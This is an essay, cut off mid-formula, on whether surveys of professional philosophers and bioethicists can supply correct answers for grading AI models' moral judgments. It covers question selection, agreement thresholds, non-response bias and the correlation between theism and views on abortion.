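# Using surveys of professional philosophers to define correct moral answers for AI models

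## What the surveys asked and what an answer key needs

Researchers usually test a language model by giving it questions and marking its replies against an answer key. People rarely dispute the key in arithmetic, but they nearly always do in ethics. Anyone who claims that more capable models judge moral questions better than weaker ones therefore needs to say which answers are right. One candidate is whatever professional philosophers think, since they work on such questions for a living and many of their opinions are on record. The main record is the PhilPapers Survey, which the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in 2009 and again in 2020 through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing.

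Bourget and Chalmers did not design the survey to grade answers from people or machines. Whether it can be used that way depends a good deal on who received it, how the questions were worded, and what respondents could do other than pick a side.

### The surveys of 2009 and 2020

The first survey, in November 2009, had 30 questions and collected answers from 931 philosophers at 99 departments in Australia, Canada, continental Europe, New Zealand, the UK and the US. According to *2020 philpapers survey results*, an online summary of the later results, 89 of the departments were leading PhD-granting departments in English-speaking countries. The other ten were departments that the designers thought comparably strong in analytic philosophy, the tradition that dominates English-speaking universities.

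Bourget and Chalmers wanted questions that most analytic philosophers would know, each with a standard set of rival views and a short label for every view. According to *On the Conception and Design of the PhilPapers Survey*, they began with twenty questions, tested about forty over three rounds, and settled on thirty. They also allowed themselves one "pet question" each. Most of the thirty are not about ethics (for example, whether God exists or whether time really passes), and only one, the trolley problem, describes a case and asks what a person morally ought to do in it.

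The second survey ran from 15 October to 16 November 2020 and covered a much wider group. Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers (*Philosophers on Philosophy*, 2023). Of these, 6,112 were regular faculty in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK and the US, at departments that grant a bachelor's degree and have at least four members. The other 1,573 worked elsewhere but had published in English. Each got an email, and those who didn't respond got two reminders. The survey was completed by 1,785 people, or 23%, and the makeup of that group is a separate problem.

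The survey now had 100 questions, including the original thirty. Everyone received 40 main questions and ten drawn at random from 60 additional ones. They could then stop or answer some or all of the rest. Of the respondents, 522 stopped at 50, 338 stopped somewhere between 50 and 100, and 925 answered all 100. A typical additional question therefore went to about 300 people, a sixth of respondents, through the draw and to about 800 others who had volunteered for more.

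PhilPapers' *Survey questions* lists eating animals and the trolley cases among the main questions, but places abortion, capital punishment and human genetic engineering in the additional pool. The answers to some of the survey's plainest practical questions in ethics therefore come from the smaller and partly self-selected group.

About 30 of the 100 questions come from value theory (ethics, politics and aesthetics) and about 50 from metaphysics and epistemology (roughly, what exists and what we can know). The rest come from the history of philosophy, reflection on philosophy itself, and the philosophy of science, logic and mathematics. None comes from a non-Western or non-analytic tradition. Bourget and Chalmers say they could not find any such questions that enough of their respondents would know and that worked as multiple choice. Many respondents complained about this, and *Editors'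 thoughts* calls the criticism reasonable.

### The ethical terms

A normative question is about what is right, wrong, good or required. A verdict is a stated judgment that an act is permissible, impermissible or required. Verdicts are the obvious material for a moral answer key, but the survey also has questions about the theories behind them and about what morality is.

Philosophers usually sort theories of right action into three families. Consequentialism holds that whether an act is right depends only on how good its results are compared with those of the alternatives. Deontology holds that some acts, such as killing an innocent person or breaking a promise, can be wrong because of the kind of act they are, even when they would produce better results. In virtue ethics, the starting point is character, and the question is what a just, honest or kind person would do.

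Moral realism is a view about morality as a whole. It holds that some moral claims are true regardless of anyone's opinion. A realist and an anti-realist can agree on every verdict in the survey and still disagree about what they are doing when they give one.

The 2020 survey asked about two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge onto the track below. In both cases, acting kills one person and saves five, which is why philosophers like to compare them. Anyone who would switch but not push must think that something besides the number of deaths matters. Among the 1,401 respondents who took a side on both cases, 690 favored switching but not pushing, 370 favored both,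 334 favored neither, and seven favored pushing alone.

### One question and all its answers

The switch question has a short prompt, "five straight ahead, one on side track, turn requires switching, what ought one do?", and two main options, to switch or not to switch. Respondents could "accept" either option or merely "lean toward" it. They could also decline the choice in a number of ways, and about a quarter of them did. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives this breakdown for the 1,736 people who answered:

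| Answer to the switch question, 2020 | Share |
|---|---|
| Accept or lean toward switching, and nothing else | 62.5% |
| Accept or lean toward not switching, and nothing else | 12.6% |
| Agnostic or undecided | 7.7% |
| There is no fact of the matter | 6.2% |
| The question is too unclear to answer | 5.1% |
| An alternative view | 2.3% |
| Other | 2.2% |
| A combination of views | 1.4% |

Another 49 people skipped the question or said they were insufficiently familiar with the issue, and PhilPapers leaves them out of the total.

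There are at least three ways to calculate the share who favor switching. The first row gives 62.5%. Adding people who endorsed switching as part of a combination gives 63.4%, the figure Bourget and Chalmers print in their main results. Counting only people who chose one of the two main options gives about 83%. The same answers look like a divided profession at 63% and something close to agreement at 83%, so whoever builds a key has to pick one figure and say why. Unlike the undecided, the 6% who think there is no fact of the matter have taken a position, which is that neither option belongs in a key.

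The published shares also combine "accept" with "lean toward", so a firm conviction counts the same as a hesitant guess. The PhilPapers comparison of 2009 with 2020 also includes a weighted score: 100 for accepting an answer, 75 for leaning toward it, 50 for a neutral reply, 25 for leaning toward a rival and 0 for rejecting it. An answer key could use these weights, but they are a convention, and nobody has measured how sure philosophers are when they lean toward an answer.

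For 2009, PhilPapers' *The Survey questions* lists options to accept both answers, reject both, or take an intermediate view. In 2020, respondents could instead judge each answer separately, and could write in one of their own. Bourget and Chalmers warn against directly comparing the two years' headline figures, partly because of this change and partly because the 2020 population was much broader.

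### What the designers say the survey is for

Bourget and Chalmers name three uses for such a survey. It could tell future historians what the philosophers of 2020 believed. It could also make philosophers' beliefs about what their colleagues think more accurate, which matters because they already rely on those beliefs, for instance when deciding which views they have to take seriously. (In their notes on the first survey, Bourget and Chalmers imagine a philosopher who leaves a good argument out of a paper because she wrongly thinks most of her colleagues reject one of its premises.) Finally, if philosophy tends at all to converge on the truth, the spread of opinion might be some guide to what is true.

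They endorse only the first two roles. They are not sure that philosophy converges, so they write, "we don't make the third claim about guidance". The notes on the 2009 survey more bluntly called survey votes "likely to be a poor guide to philosophical truth".

An answer key needs the survey to fill that third role. The survey may be able to, since people often find good uses for data that its collectors never had in mind. But whoever builds the key has to supply the argument for trusting the answers.

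### Four requirements

A usable key for moral questions needs:

1. a determinate question, which everyone who answers it understands in the same way;
2. one defensible answer, so that a model that gives a different one has made a mistake;
3. a reason to trust the source of the answer;
4. answers that do not change with irrelevant details of the asking.

Some of the survey's questions are more determinate than others, partly by choice. Bourget and Chalmers kept the wording short because they thought any longer explanation would be tendentious and would itself need explaining. That is reasonable for a survey of broad allegiances but more awkward for an answer key. The abortion question is fairly determinate, since it specifies the first trimester and no special circumstances. The question on human genetic engineering gives only the options "permissible" and "impermissible", so one respondent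 may have had inherited disease in mind while another was thinking of taller children.

Even the trolley question, which looks precise, has no obvious option for a philosopher who thinks that switching is permissible but not required. The prompt is about what one ought to do, whereas the original philosophical puzzle was about what one may do. "Permissible" is the most common word among the write-in answers. For the footbridge case, PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives "jump" as the most common write-in word, presumably from people who would rather throw themselves off the bridge than push somebody else.

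Some survey questions that sound moral ask what respondents would do rather than what they should do. One asks whether they would enter Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give a person any experiences they liked. Bourget and Chalmers later wondered whether they should have asked if entering is rational. A philosopher who answered "no" was reporting what they would do, so a model that answered "yes" would not be wrong.

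Requiring one defensible answer per question rules out more of the questions. Bourget and Chalmers concede that their options were often "neither exclusive nor exhaustive". On the choice between deontology, consequentialism and virtue ethics, about 15% of respondents endorsed a combination, and it is hard to see which answer a key could mark as correct. Bourget and Chalmers also suspect that some respondents never noticed the options for combined and alternative answers, so the figures may understate how many philosophers reject the choice as offered. The three options in the question on eating animals (omnivorism, vegetarianism, veganism) answer two questions, whether one may eat animals and whether one may eat animal products such as milk and eggs. Vegetarians agree with vegans on the first and with omnivores on the second, so a key-builder would do better to split the question in two.

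Most of the philosophical argument is about whether to trust the source: who took the survey, whether specialists in ethics deserve extra weight, and whether agreement among philosophers is evidence of anything beyond a shared education. Even if a question is well worded and a large majority agrees on the answer, that answer is no use as a key if the respondents are no better at ethics than anyone else.

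Stability is easier to test. If philosophers judge the switch case differently just after reading the footbridge case, their answers partly reflect the order of the questions, which has no bearing on what anyone ought to do. In 2009 the survey software shuffled the questions and the answer options for each respondent. Shuffling keeps any single order from skewing the totals, but it doesn't make individual judgments more stable. A published share of 63% could come from philosophers who would each give the same answer in any order, or from a group in which many would have answered differently in a different order.

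## Finding the moral questions on which philosophers nearly agree

An answer key needs one defensible answer per question. The simplest way to get that is to keep only the questions on which philosophers nearly agree. A model's answer needs more justification if it contradicts four in five philosophers than if it contradicts half of them. The number of questions that remain depends on how much agreement the key-builder requires and how they count people who refused to pick a side. At a threshold of 80%, different ways of counting those people leave zero, one or four questions from the 2020 survey.

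### The 2020 results

The table gives the most popular and second most popular answers to each of the main normative questions in the PhilPapers survey. The figures are inclusive shares, meaning the percentage of respondents to each question who accept or lean toward an answer. Someone who endorsed two answers counts under both, and people who gave some other kind of answer are still included in the total.

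| Question | Most popular answer | Share | Closest rival | Share | People answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion (first trimester) | Permissible | 81.7% | Impermissible | 13.1% | 1,122 |
| Experience machine | Would not enter | 76.9% | Would enter | 13.3% | 1,642 |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible | 75.1% | Permissible | 17.7% | 1,122 |
| Human genetic engineering | Permissible | 64.2% | Impermissible | 19.5% | 1,059 |
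| Trolley, switch case | Switch | 63.4% | Don't switch | 13.3% | 1,736 |
| Trolley, footbridge case | Don't push | 56.0% | Push | 22.0% | 1,740 |
| Eating animals | Omnivorism | 48.0% | Vegetarianism | 26.5% | 1,764 |
| Ethical theory | Virtue ethics | 37.0% | Deontology | 32.1% | 1,741 |

Philosophers agree much more about some practical cases than about the theories meant to explain them. Consequentialism, at 30.6%, is close behind deontology, but their order reverses when only people who endorsed a single theory are counted. On that count, virtue ethics has 25.0%, consequentialism 21.4% and deontology 19.7%. An answer key with virtue ethics as the correct theory would therefore mark three quarters of the profession wrong or incomplete.

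Philosophers aren't close to a consensus on the survey's broader questions of value either. On what makes a life go well, 53.2% favor an "objective list", the view that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Socialism gets 53.0% against 29.5% for capitalism, and 50.7% reject an anthropocentric environmental ethics, on which nature matters only for the sake of humans.

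Agreement of 80% is rare outside ethics too. The leading answer on abortion has the highest inclusive share of any answer in the whole survey, excluding a question about which beings are conscious, where respondents judged each kind of being separately. Non-skeptical realism about the external world, roughly the view that there is a world outside our minds and we can know about it, got 79.5%, so even this view narrowly misses an 80% threshold.

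### Where the 80% line falls

80% is an arbitrary threshold, but it is a fair reading of "nearly agree". It is also where the method of counting matters most, so the next table counts the two-option questions in three ways.

| Answer | Inclusive share | Two-way share | Bias-corrected share, skipped answers included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion permissible | 81.7% | 86.2% | 77.7% |
| Would not enter the experience machine | 76.9% | 85.2% | 68.3% |
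| Capital punishment impermissible | 75.1% | 80.9% | 75.4% |
| Switch the trolley | 63.4% | 82.7% | 58.6% |
| Genetic engineering permissible | 64.2% | 76.7% | 53.1% |
| Don't push the man | 56.0% | 71.8% | 53.1% |

The two-way share counts only people who chose one of the two main options. On abortion, 917 people favored "permissible" and 147 favored "impermissible", so the two-way share is 917 out of 1,064, or 86.2%. Four answers pass the threshold on two-way shares, only the abortion answer passes on inclusive shares, and none pass on the corrected figures.

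Bourget and Chalmers produced the corrected figures by reweighting the answers so that respondents matched the invited philosophers in gender and area of specialization. On abortion, the uncorrected share is also 77.7% when the total includes skipped answers, so the corrected figure doesn't show that the near-consensus was an artifact of who replied. Of the 1,180 people who saw the question, 58 skipped it or said they were insufficiently familiar with the issue, and including them lowers the share below 80%.

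As shares of the two main options alone, like the other two-way shares, the corrected figures are 85.7% for abortion, 84.0% for the experience machine, 83.0% for capital punishment and 82.0% for switching, so all four pass again. How people who gave no answer are counted therefore matters much more than the correction, at least for the biases that Bourget and Chalmers could measure.

The number of answers that pass also depends on the threshold. At 75%, three pass on inclusive shares, though the answer on capital punishment passes by only a tenth of a percentage point. At 85%, two pass on two-way shares. At 90%, none passes on any measure.

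Some of these results also clear the 80% threshold by less than the margin of error. If the 1,122 people who answered the abortion question were a random sample, the margin of error on 81.7% would be about 2.3 points in either direction, so the true figure could be below 80%. They weren't a random sample, which adds uncertainty that no formula can measure. Someone building an answer key shouldn't attach much importance to the difference between 79% and 81%.

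### What each count assumes about "other"

The inclusive share counts everyone who answered outside the main options as not supporting the answer, whatever their reason. The two-way share excludes them, which means assuming either that they have nothing to contribute or that they would have split like everyone else if forced to choose. Including skipped answers in the total goes further than the inclusive share, because even people who say they don't know the topic then count against an answer.

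None of these assumptions fits everyone who answered the PhilPapers switch question. The inclusive share understates agreement because it counts undecided philosophers as opponents of switching. But the two-way share ignores those who object that there is no fact of the matter.

A more careful count would drop respondents who were undecided or found the question unclear, but keep everyone who took a position, including the position that the question has no answer. Switching then gets about 73%. If "too unclear" also counts as an objection, which seems reasonable when deciding whether the question belongs in an answer key, the figure falls to 69%. Both figures are too low for a near-consensus, so the trolley case counts as one only if we ignore the people who objected to the question.

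The abortion result depends much less on how other answers are counted, because few people gave them. The share for "permissible" would be the 81.7% in the table if all of these people opposed it, and about 87% if they all supported it. For switching, the range is 63% to 87%. A range that wide is a reason to be cautious about the question, however one interprets the other answers.

Philosophers who fall in the "other" group on one question can still have opinions on different questions. *My Survey Responses*, a page in the online philosophers' directory PhilPeople, shows the public answers of one respondent, who accepts that capital punishment is impermissible, leans toward veganism, and marks the experience machine question as too unclear to answer. That last answer lowers the apparent agreement in inclusive shares but is excluded from two-way shares.

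The weighted scores that PhilPapers uses to compare 2009 with 2020 offer another way to handle such replies, since they give a neutral answer half credit. But an 80-point threshold is a strange test for these scores, because they mix agreement with confidence. If every philosopher leaned toward the same answer, it would score 75 and fail. Anyone building an answer key who cares about both agreement and confidence would do better to report them separately.

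The inclusive share seems the best default for building an answer key. It may exclude some usable questions, which makes the key shorter, but the two-way share lets in answers that a sizable minority regards as unfounded, and every model marked against those answers gets a misleading score.

### How much of the four survives

Even the more generous count of four is too high, because it includes the experience machine question, which is about what respondents would do, not what is right. The answers may be decent evidence of what philosophers value, but they are not moral verdicts.

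Of the four questions, only the one about switching the trolley was asked before 2020, and agreement on it declined. According to PhilPapers, the share of philosophers at comparable departments who favored "switch" fell from 68.2% in 2009 to 66.2% in 2020, while the share who favored "don't switch" rose from 7.6% to 11.9%. Among those who chose one of the two, the share favoring "switch" fell from about 90% to 85%.

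Philosophers who answered in both years moved further. Their two-way share for switching fell from about 92% to 86% in eleven years, and this swing toward not switching was their largest on any of the thirty shared questions. Some may have changed their minds, but the 2020 survey also added the footbridge case, which is known to affect answers to the switch case and could account for part of the change. The cause remains uncertain, and the near-consensus might not last another eleven years.

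Splitting the eating question into meat and other animal products shows agreement that isn't visible in the headline figures. Among people who chose exactly one of the three diets, 54% chose omnivorism, so the profession is close to evenly divided on meat. (Specialists in ethics are somewhat more critical of meat than other philosophers.) But omnivores and vegetarians, who together make up 81% of the same group, both think that other animal products are permissible in ordinary circumstances. This is a fifth near-consensus on a two-way count, though it doesn't appear in the published results. It fails on the inclusive approach, because people who gave other kinds of answers go back into the total.

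Four questions remain. Abortion qualifies on any reasonable count that leaves out skipped answers, and capital punishment qualifies on a fairly generous one. The switch case and animal products qualify only if the standard for near agreement is loosened further. A model that guessed at random on four yes-or-no questions would answer all of them correctly one time in sixteen.

A ready-made data file may include even fewer of these questions. The *Dataset Card for PhilPapers Survey 2020* on Hugging Face, a website where developers share data and models, describes a machine-readable version of the results that lists only the 40 main questions. Abortion and capital punishment were additional questions, so an answer key built from that file would lack the two strongest candidates but keep the experience machine.

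### Why the settled questions are missing

So few moral questions show near agreement partly because the survey didn't include the easy ones. Bourget and Chalmers wanted questions familiar to at least half of the people they invited, and a philosophical question usually becomes familiar because people have been arguing about it. Hardly anyone writes papers for and against torturing children for amusement, so there is no standard debate with two labeled sides for a survey to ask about.

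The planning document for the survey, *PhilPapers Survey 2020* (2020), shows how thorough this filter was. It lists the questions included in the survey and many that were rejected. The rejected questions in applied ethics include euthanasia, selling bodily organs, animal rights and drugs that improve thinking. Another asked whether effective altruism, doing as much good as possible with one's resources, is required or optional. There was even a question on infanticide, with the options "impermissible" and "sometimes permissible". Neither list contains a question as settled as whether slavery or cruelty for fun is wrong. As far as the document shows, nobody proposed such questions, so they were not left out for lack of space.

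An essay in the magazine The Point raises a different objection to the selection. It argues that the format favors disputes that can be reduced to two or three options, and so misses philosophers who challenge the question instead of answering it. One example is Cora Diamond, who is clearly troubled by eating animals but thinks the usual arguments against it are mistaken about what is wrong with it. Another is the view, which the essay attributes to Martha Nussbaum and Iris Murdoch, that ethics is mainly about seeing a situation properly, and that people don't face a fixed set of choices.

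That criticism is fair if the survey is meant to describe philosophy, but it matters less for an answer key, which needs questions that have answers. It does imply that the survey's format produces some of both the agreement and the disagreement. A philosopher who would describe a situation at length before judging it either gets recorded as "other" or picks the nearest label and looks more committed than they are.

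The best evidence that the choice of questions keeps agreement down comes from the survey itself. Its question about other minds covers which of ten groups have some conscious members. Some of these groups are disputed, such as fish, flies and future AI systems, but almost nobody doubts that adult humans are conscious. For adult humans, PhilPapers reports 95.2% agreement, with 0.2% against. So philosophers can agree nearly unanimously when the answer is obvious. About 5% didn't endorse even that answer, which gives a rough idea of the highest agreement a survey could find.

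So the survey measures agreement on only a few questions that made good debates, which isn't enough to show how much philosophers agree about morality overall.

### Moral fixed points

The natural remedy is to write new questions about settled matters. *The Moral Fixed Points* (2014), by the philosophers Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau, provides a starting list. Their examples include the claims that it is wrong to kill people for recreation, to torture others for causing an inconvenience, and to break a promise someone is relying on merely because keeping it would be a nuisance. They also hold that there is some moral reason to help people in distress when helping is very easy and requires very little sacrifice.

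Most of the claims include the qualifier "pro tanto", which means that the feature they describe always counts against an act, though something else might outweigh it. For example, breaking a promise for convenience is pro tanto wrong even if breaking it also happens to save a life.

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau think these propositions are conceptual truths, as well as widely accepted. On their view, the propositions are true because of what moral concepts are, and a set of rules that contradicted them would not be a moral system for beings like us. They point to several marks of conceptual truth: the propositions could not have been false, they set the limits of morality as a subject, people can know them by reflection alone, and denying them bewilders anyone who understands the terms.

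They wanted to defend a version of moral realism on which moral facts are not part of the natural world that science studies. If some moral claims are true as a matter of concepts, then error theorists, who say that no moral claim is true, have made a conceptual mistake. On one of the survey's additional questions, 5.3% of respondents accepted or leaned toward error theory. The obvious objection is that error theorists seem to understand the word "wrong" as well as anyone does. They know what it would take for an act to be wrong, and they deny that any act meets that condition.

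Someone building an answer key doesn't need to settle whether concepts alone make these propositions true. It is enough that they are true and that almost everyone accepts them. Agreement would probably exceed 90%, somewhat like the figure for human consciousness, and most of the rest would probably be error theorists and people who dislike such questions. These are estimates, because the survey included no questions about these propositions.

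Such a key would hardly separate one model from another. A test item is informative only if some test-takers get it wrong. If a fraction *p* of models answers an item correctly, the variance in their scores on it is *p*(1 − *p*). It is 0.25 when half of them succeed and about 0.01 when 99% do, so the easier item contributes about a twenty-fifth as much variation. Any competent chatbot will agree that it is wrong to torture people for being inconvenient, and a thousand more such items would make the test longer without making it much more informative.

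The qualifier "pro tanto" makes this worse because it removes the difficult part of moral judgment, which is deciding what to do when a promise conflicts with someone's safety or when helping one person harms another. The fixed points identify which considerations count, but reasonable people mostly disagree about how much they count.

The easy items are still useful. A model that fails them has something badly wrong with it, which is good to know before examining its answers about capital punishment. As a minimum standard, the fixed points are better than anything in the PhilPapers Survey. But testing the claim that more capable models judge moral questions better requires questions that weaker models sometimes get wrong, and philosophers tend to agree less as questions get harder. The answer key therefore needs questions that are difficult for the model but easy for experts. There may not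 be many of those in ethics, though there are plenty in mathematics.

### Counting instead of guessing

If published surveys contain so few usable questions, someone building an answer key might instead ask a few philosophers which answers their colleagues would accept. Bourget and Chalmers ran a metasurvey alongside the first survey in 2009 that provides evidence about how well this works. According to PhilPapers, it asked people to estimate what percentage of the target philosophers would accept or lean toward each of the main positions, so the organizers could compare the estimates with the actual results.

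In *What do philosophers believe?* (2014), Bourget and Chalmers concluded that philosophers as a whole had quite inaccurate beliefs about how views were distributed in their own profession. The philosophers were guessing about debates they had taught and written about, in a discipline small enough that many of them knew each other.

A philosopher's sense of what most philosophers think probably comes from their own department, the journals they read and the arguments they hear most often, none of which is a fair sample. Philosophers write few papers about a view that everyone takes for granted, but they may write dozens about a minority view with a striking argument behind it. Someone who judged opinion from the literature could easily conclude that philosophers are evenly split on a question when most of them agree, or the reverse.

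The metasurvey has limits as evidence about moral verdicts. It used the questions from the 2009 survey, and only the switch case asked for a moral verdict, so nobody has tested how well philosophers can guess their colleagues' views on abortion or capital punishment. Bourget and Chalmers did not repeat the metasurvey. *PhilPapers Survey 2020* explains that it would be less interesting now that the results of the first survey were well known. Still, it would be strange to doubt that philosophers think recreational killing is wrong because they misjudged each other's views on the theory of reference. A guess about philosophers' views is good enough for the fixed points, but not for questions that people dispute.

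### What bioethicists agree on

In *Bioethicists Today*, Leah Pierson and colleagues (2024) report the results of the Views in Bioethics Survey, which collected answers from 824 bioethicists in the United States on moral questions, including some that the PhilPapers Survey left out. Bioethics deals with moral problems in medicine and the life sciences, and people come to it from medicine, law and the social sciences as well as from philosophy. The sample therefore covers fewer countries and a narrower subject than Bourget and Chalmers', but its members have more varied training.

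Abortion again came out near the top, with about 87% of respondents calling it ethically permissible. That is slightly higher than the inclusive share among philosophers, but the gap doesn't mean much because the wording and answer options differ. The more useful result is that both surveys put the share above 80%, despite covering different professions and recruiting respondents differently. The professions overlap, so the two surveys are not fully independent.

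The results on choosing embryos are more useful to anyone writing questions. About 82% of the bioethicists thought it permissible to select embryos on the basis of medical traits, but only about 22% said the same of non-medical traits. Bourget and Chalmers asked whether human genetic engineering is permissible, and 64.2% said it is, while 16% gave some other kind of answer. Selecting an embryo isn't the same as engineering one, but it seems likely that the broad question hid a similar division. If so, some of the apparent disagreement among philosophers comes from respondents imagining different cases, and a more specific question would reduce it. Anyone building an answer key with money for a new survey should probably make the existing questions more specific before inventing new ones.

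Other topics divided the bioethicists. About 59% thought it permissible for clinicians to help patients end their own lives, a majority but far below the 80% threshold. Only about 15% thought it permissible to pay people for organs such as kidneys. Whether the share who thought it impermissible passes 80% again depends on how one counts the people who took neither side.

A useful answer key would need questions like the one about organs. Pierson and colleagues found that bioethicists were less likely than the American public to think it permissible to compensate donors. Unlike a question about cruelty for fun, this one could distinguish a model that judges as the experts do from one that repeats common opinion. It also depends most on the experts' judgment. When the experts agree with each other but much of the public disagrees, a model that gives the public's answer is mistaken only if the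 experts are right. Whether they know more about ethics hardly matters on questions where everyone else agrees with them.

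## Checking who answered and who becomes a philosopher

On a contested question, such as whether to pay organ donors, an answer key can be no more reliable than the judgment of the people whose answers it uses. Fewer than a quarter of the philosophers whom Bourget and Chalmers invited in 2020 finished the survey. Those invited were already an unusual group, since each had chosen philosophy and nearly all had found a lasting job in it.

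Statisticians have ways of dealing with selection in who answered the survey, because Bourget and Chalmers know whom they invited and can compare those people with the ones who replied. Selection in who becomes a philosopher is harder to deal with, because nobody has a list of the people who ought to have become philosophers.

### The people who answered

Respondent bias is the difference between the philosophers who took the survey and those who were invited. Enthusiast bias is the difference between respondents who went on to the optional questions and those who stopped at the required 50. It affects only the optional questions, such as those on abortion, capital punishment and genetic engineering.

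The response rate fell from 47% in 2009 to 23% in 2020. The 2009 survey went to 1,972 philosophers, according to Gizmodo's *What percentage of philosophers believe in God?*, and 931 replied. The wider pool of invitees in 2020 explains only a little of the drop, because just 27% took part even at departments comparable to those of 2009. Another 487 people agreed to take the 2020 survey but never finished it.

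To measure respondent bias, Bourget and Chalmers needed information about people who never replied. They took it from the PhilPeople directory, which lists philosophers' employers and publications. They assigned each person to the area they had published in most, and used US census records to guess gender from first names. They then divided each group's share of the respondents by its share of the invitees. A ratio of 1 means that a group is represented in proportion. Multiplying a group's ratio by the overall response rate gives its approximate response rate.

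| Group | Representation ratio | Implied response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphysics and epistemology | 1.54 | 36% |
| Science, logic and mathematics | 0.93 | 22% |
| Value theory | 0.89 | 21% |
| History of philosophy | 0.73 | 17% |
| Non-Western and other traditions | 0.51 | 12% |
| Men | 1.12 | 26% |
| Women | 0.77 | 18% |
| Working in the UK | 1.15 | 27% |
| Working in the US | 0.97 | 23% |
| Working in Africa | 0.67 | 16% |

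Specialists in metaphysics or epistemology were three times as likely to answer as specialists in non-Western or other traditions. That isn't surprising, since about half of the questions came from metaphysics and epistemology. Specialists in value theory, the area that matters most for a moral answer key, were slightly underrepresented.

Respondents who answered more questions lean the same way. The number of questions a respondent answered correlates weakly with being male (0.13), belonging to the analytic tradition (0.12) and working in metaphysics and epistemology (0.10). It correlates negatively with belonging to the continental tradition (−0.13), the family of mostly French and German approaches that includes Heidegger and Foucault. These correlations are small, but they add to the survey's existing tilt on the additional questions.

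### What the corrections change

Enthusiast bias is easy to remove. For each additional question, Bourget and Chalmers could drop the volunteers' answers and keep only those from the random sixth of respondents who were assigned the question as one of their required 50. This would shrink the sample to about 300 people.

Including the volunteers reversed the result on one question, which asked whether respondents would choose immortality. Of everyone who saw it, 43.3% said yes and 39.9% said no, but in the random sixth, 36.7% said yes and 44.1% said no. About 46% of the volunteers must therefore have said yes, so people who would choose immortality were more willing to continue the survey.

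The moral verdicts changed much less. Removing the volunteers raised the share who think abortion permissible from 77.7% to 79.0% and the share who think capital punishment impermissible from 72.4% to 73.9%. It lowered support for genetic engineering from 58.8% to 56.3%. These percentages include skipped answers in the total. With 300 people, the margin of error is around five points, so these changes could easily be due to chance.

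Correcting for respondent bias requires weighting, so that each respondent from an overrepresented group counts as less than one person and each from an underrepresented group counts as more. If the weights depended only on specialization, a metaphysician would count as 1/1.54, or about 0.65 of a person, and a specialist in a non-Western tradition as 1/0.51, or nearly two people. Bourget and Chalmers weighted by specialization and gender together. They left out region because it has little to do with most philosophical views, and because dividing respondents by all three would have left too few in each group.

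The weighting moved only two answers in the survey by more than five points, and neither is about ethics. The larger change was in support for the view that contradictions can never be true, which fell from 54.2% to 44.8%. Among the moral questions, support for genetic engineering and for switching the trolley each fell by about three points, while the answers on abortion and capital punishment moved by less than two points, in opposite directions.

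### What weighting cannot reach

Weighting works only if the people who answered think like the people in the same group who didn't. For example, one female ethicist who replied may represent several who didn't respond to three emails. The assumption is weakest for the groups with the lowest response rates. If only 12% of specialists in non-Western and other traditions replied, they may well be the ones who object least to multiple-choice questions about philosophy. Even among people who completed the survey, some non-analytic respondents told Bourget and Chalmers that they felt "somewhat alienated by the questions", as The Point notes.

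It is possible to drop the assumption altogether and ask what the survey shows if non-respondents could believe anything. Let *r* be the response rate, *p* the share of respondents who give an answer, and *q* the unknown share of non-respondents who would have given it. The share in the whole invited population is then

*rp* + (1 − *r*)*q*.

Since *q* lies between 0 and 1, the population share lies between *rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*). For abortion, *r* is 0.232 and *p* is 0.79 (the share in the random sixth), so the population share is between 18% and 95%. The ranges for the other verdicts are equally wide.

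| Answer | Respondents | Lowest possible | Highest possible | Majority fails if non-respondents' share is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion permissible | 79.0% | 18% | 95% | 41% |
| Capital punishment impermissible | 73.9% | 17% | 94% | 43% |
| Switch the trolley | 61.7% | 14% | 91% | 46% |
| Don't push the man | 54.6% | 13% | 89% | 49% |

The last column is more useful than the extremes, which are implausible because they require every non-respondent to hold the same view. Fewer than half of invited philosophers would think abortion permissible only if the share were at least 38 points lower among non-respondents than among respondents. A gap that large is hard to believe between colleagues in the same departments. For the footbridge case, a gap of six points would be enough, so it isn't safe to say that most philosophers would refuse to push.

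Non-response can overturn a near-consensus much more easily than a majority. Among people in the random sixth who took a side on abortion, 86% chose "permissible". If the non-respondents who would have taken a side split 78 to 22, the two-way share for the profession would fall below 80%. An eight-point gap between respondents and non-respondents is quite plausible. The abortion result is therefore reliable enough for an answer key that needs only a majority, but using it in one that requires 80% agreement means guessing the views of people who didn't reply.

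Bourget and Chalmers could cheaply get a better estimate of how non-respondents would have answered. Comparing prompt respondents with those who needed two reminders might show which way reluctant philosophers lean. Better still, someone could pay a few hundred randomly chosen non-respondents to answer five questions.

Even if everyone on the list had responded, the results would describe only those people. The list leaves out very small departments, people who don't publish in English and, in the main English-speaking countries, the many philosophers on temporary contracts. The data card on Hugging Face warns against generalizing to all philosophers, because the respondents chose to take part.

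### Theism and the abortion answer

About 80% of respondents described themselves as analytic philosophers and 6% as continental. About 56% worked in the United States and another 24% in the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand or Ireland. Countries that had fewer than five respondents or that the published table doesn't name contributed 44 people in total. Any respondents from India, Japan or mainland China are among those 44.

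Religion matters most for a moral answer key. Only 18.9% of respondents accept or lean toward theism, while 66.9% accept or lean toward atheism. Theism and the view that abortion is permissible have a correlation of −0.65, one of the strongest in the survey. A correlation of 0 would mean no connection, and −1 would mean that respondents who accept either view always reject the other, and vice versa. The near-consensus on abortion therefore depends on the share of theists in the profession.

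Counts from a related case show how to work this out. Libertarians about free will think that people have free will and that it requires choices that earlier causes don't settle. PhilPapers' *Free will* cross-tabulates this view with others. In the abortion table, 120 of 211 libertarians (57%) think abortion is permissible, compared with 726 of the other 796 people (91%).

Suppose that a fraction *L* of the profession were libertarians and that each group kept its present opinions. The share who think abortion permissible would be

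57*L* + 91(1 − *L*) percent.

At the present *L* of 21%, this gives 84%. It drops below 80% once about a third of the profession are libertarians, and to about 77% at 40%. Views on free will probably don't explain much of this drop. In another of the PhilPapers tables, 167 of 301 libertarians are theists, compared with 147 of 1,230 others, so libertarianism is partly a proxy for being religious.

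For theism itself, the calculation has to start from the correlation. If every answer is treated as a plain yes or no, the gap between two groups is roughly

*c* × √[*a*(1 − *a*) / *g*(1 − *g*)],

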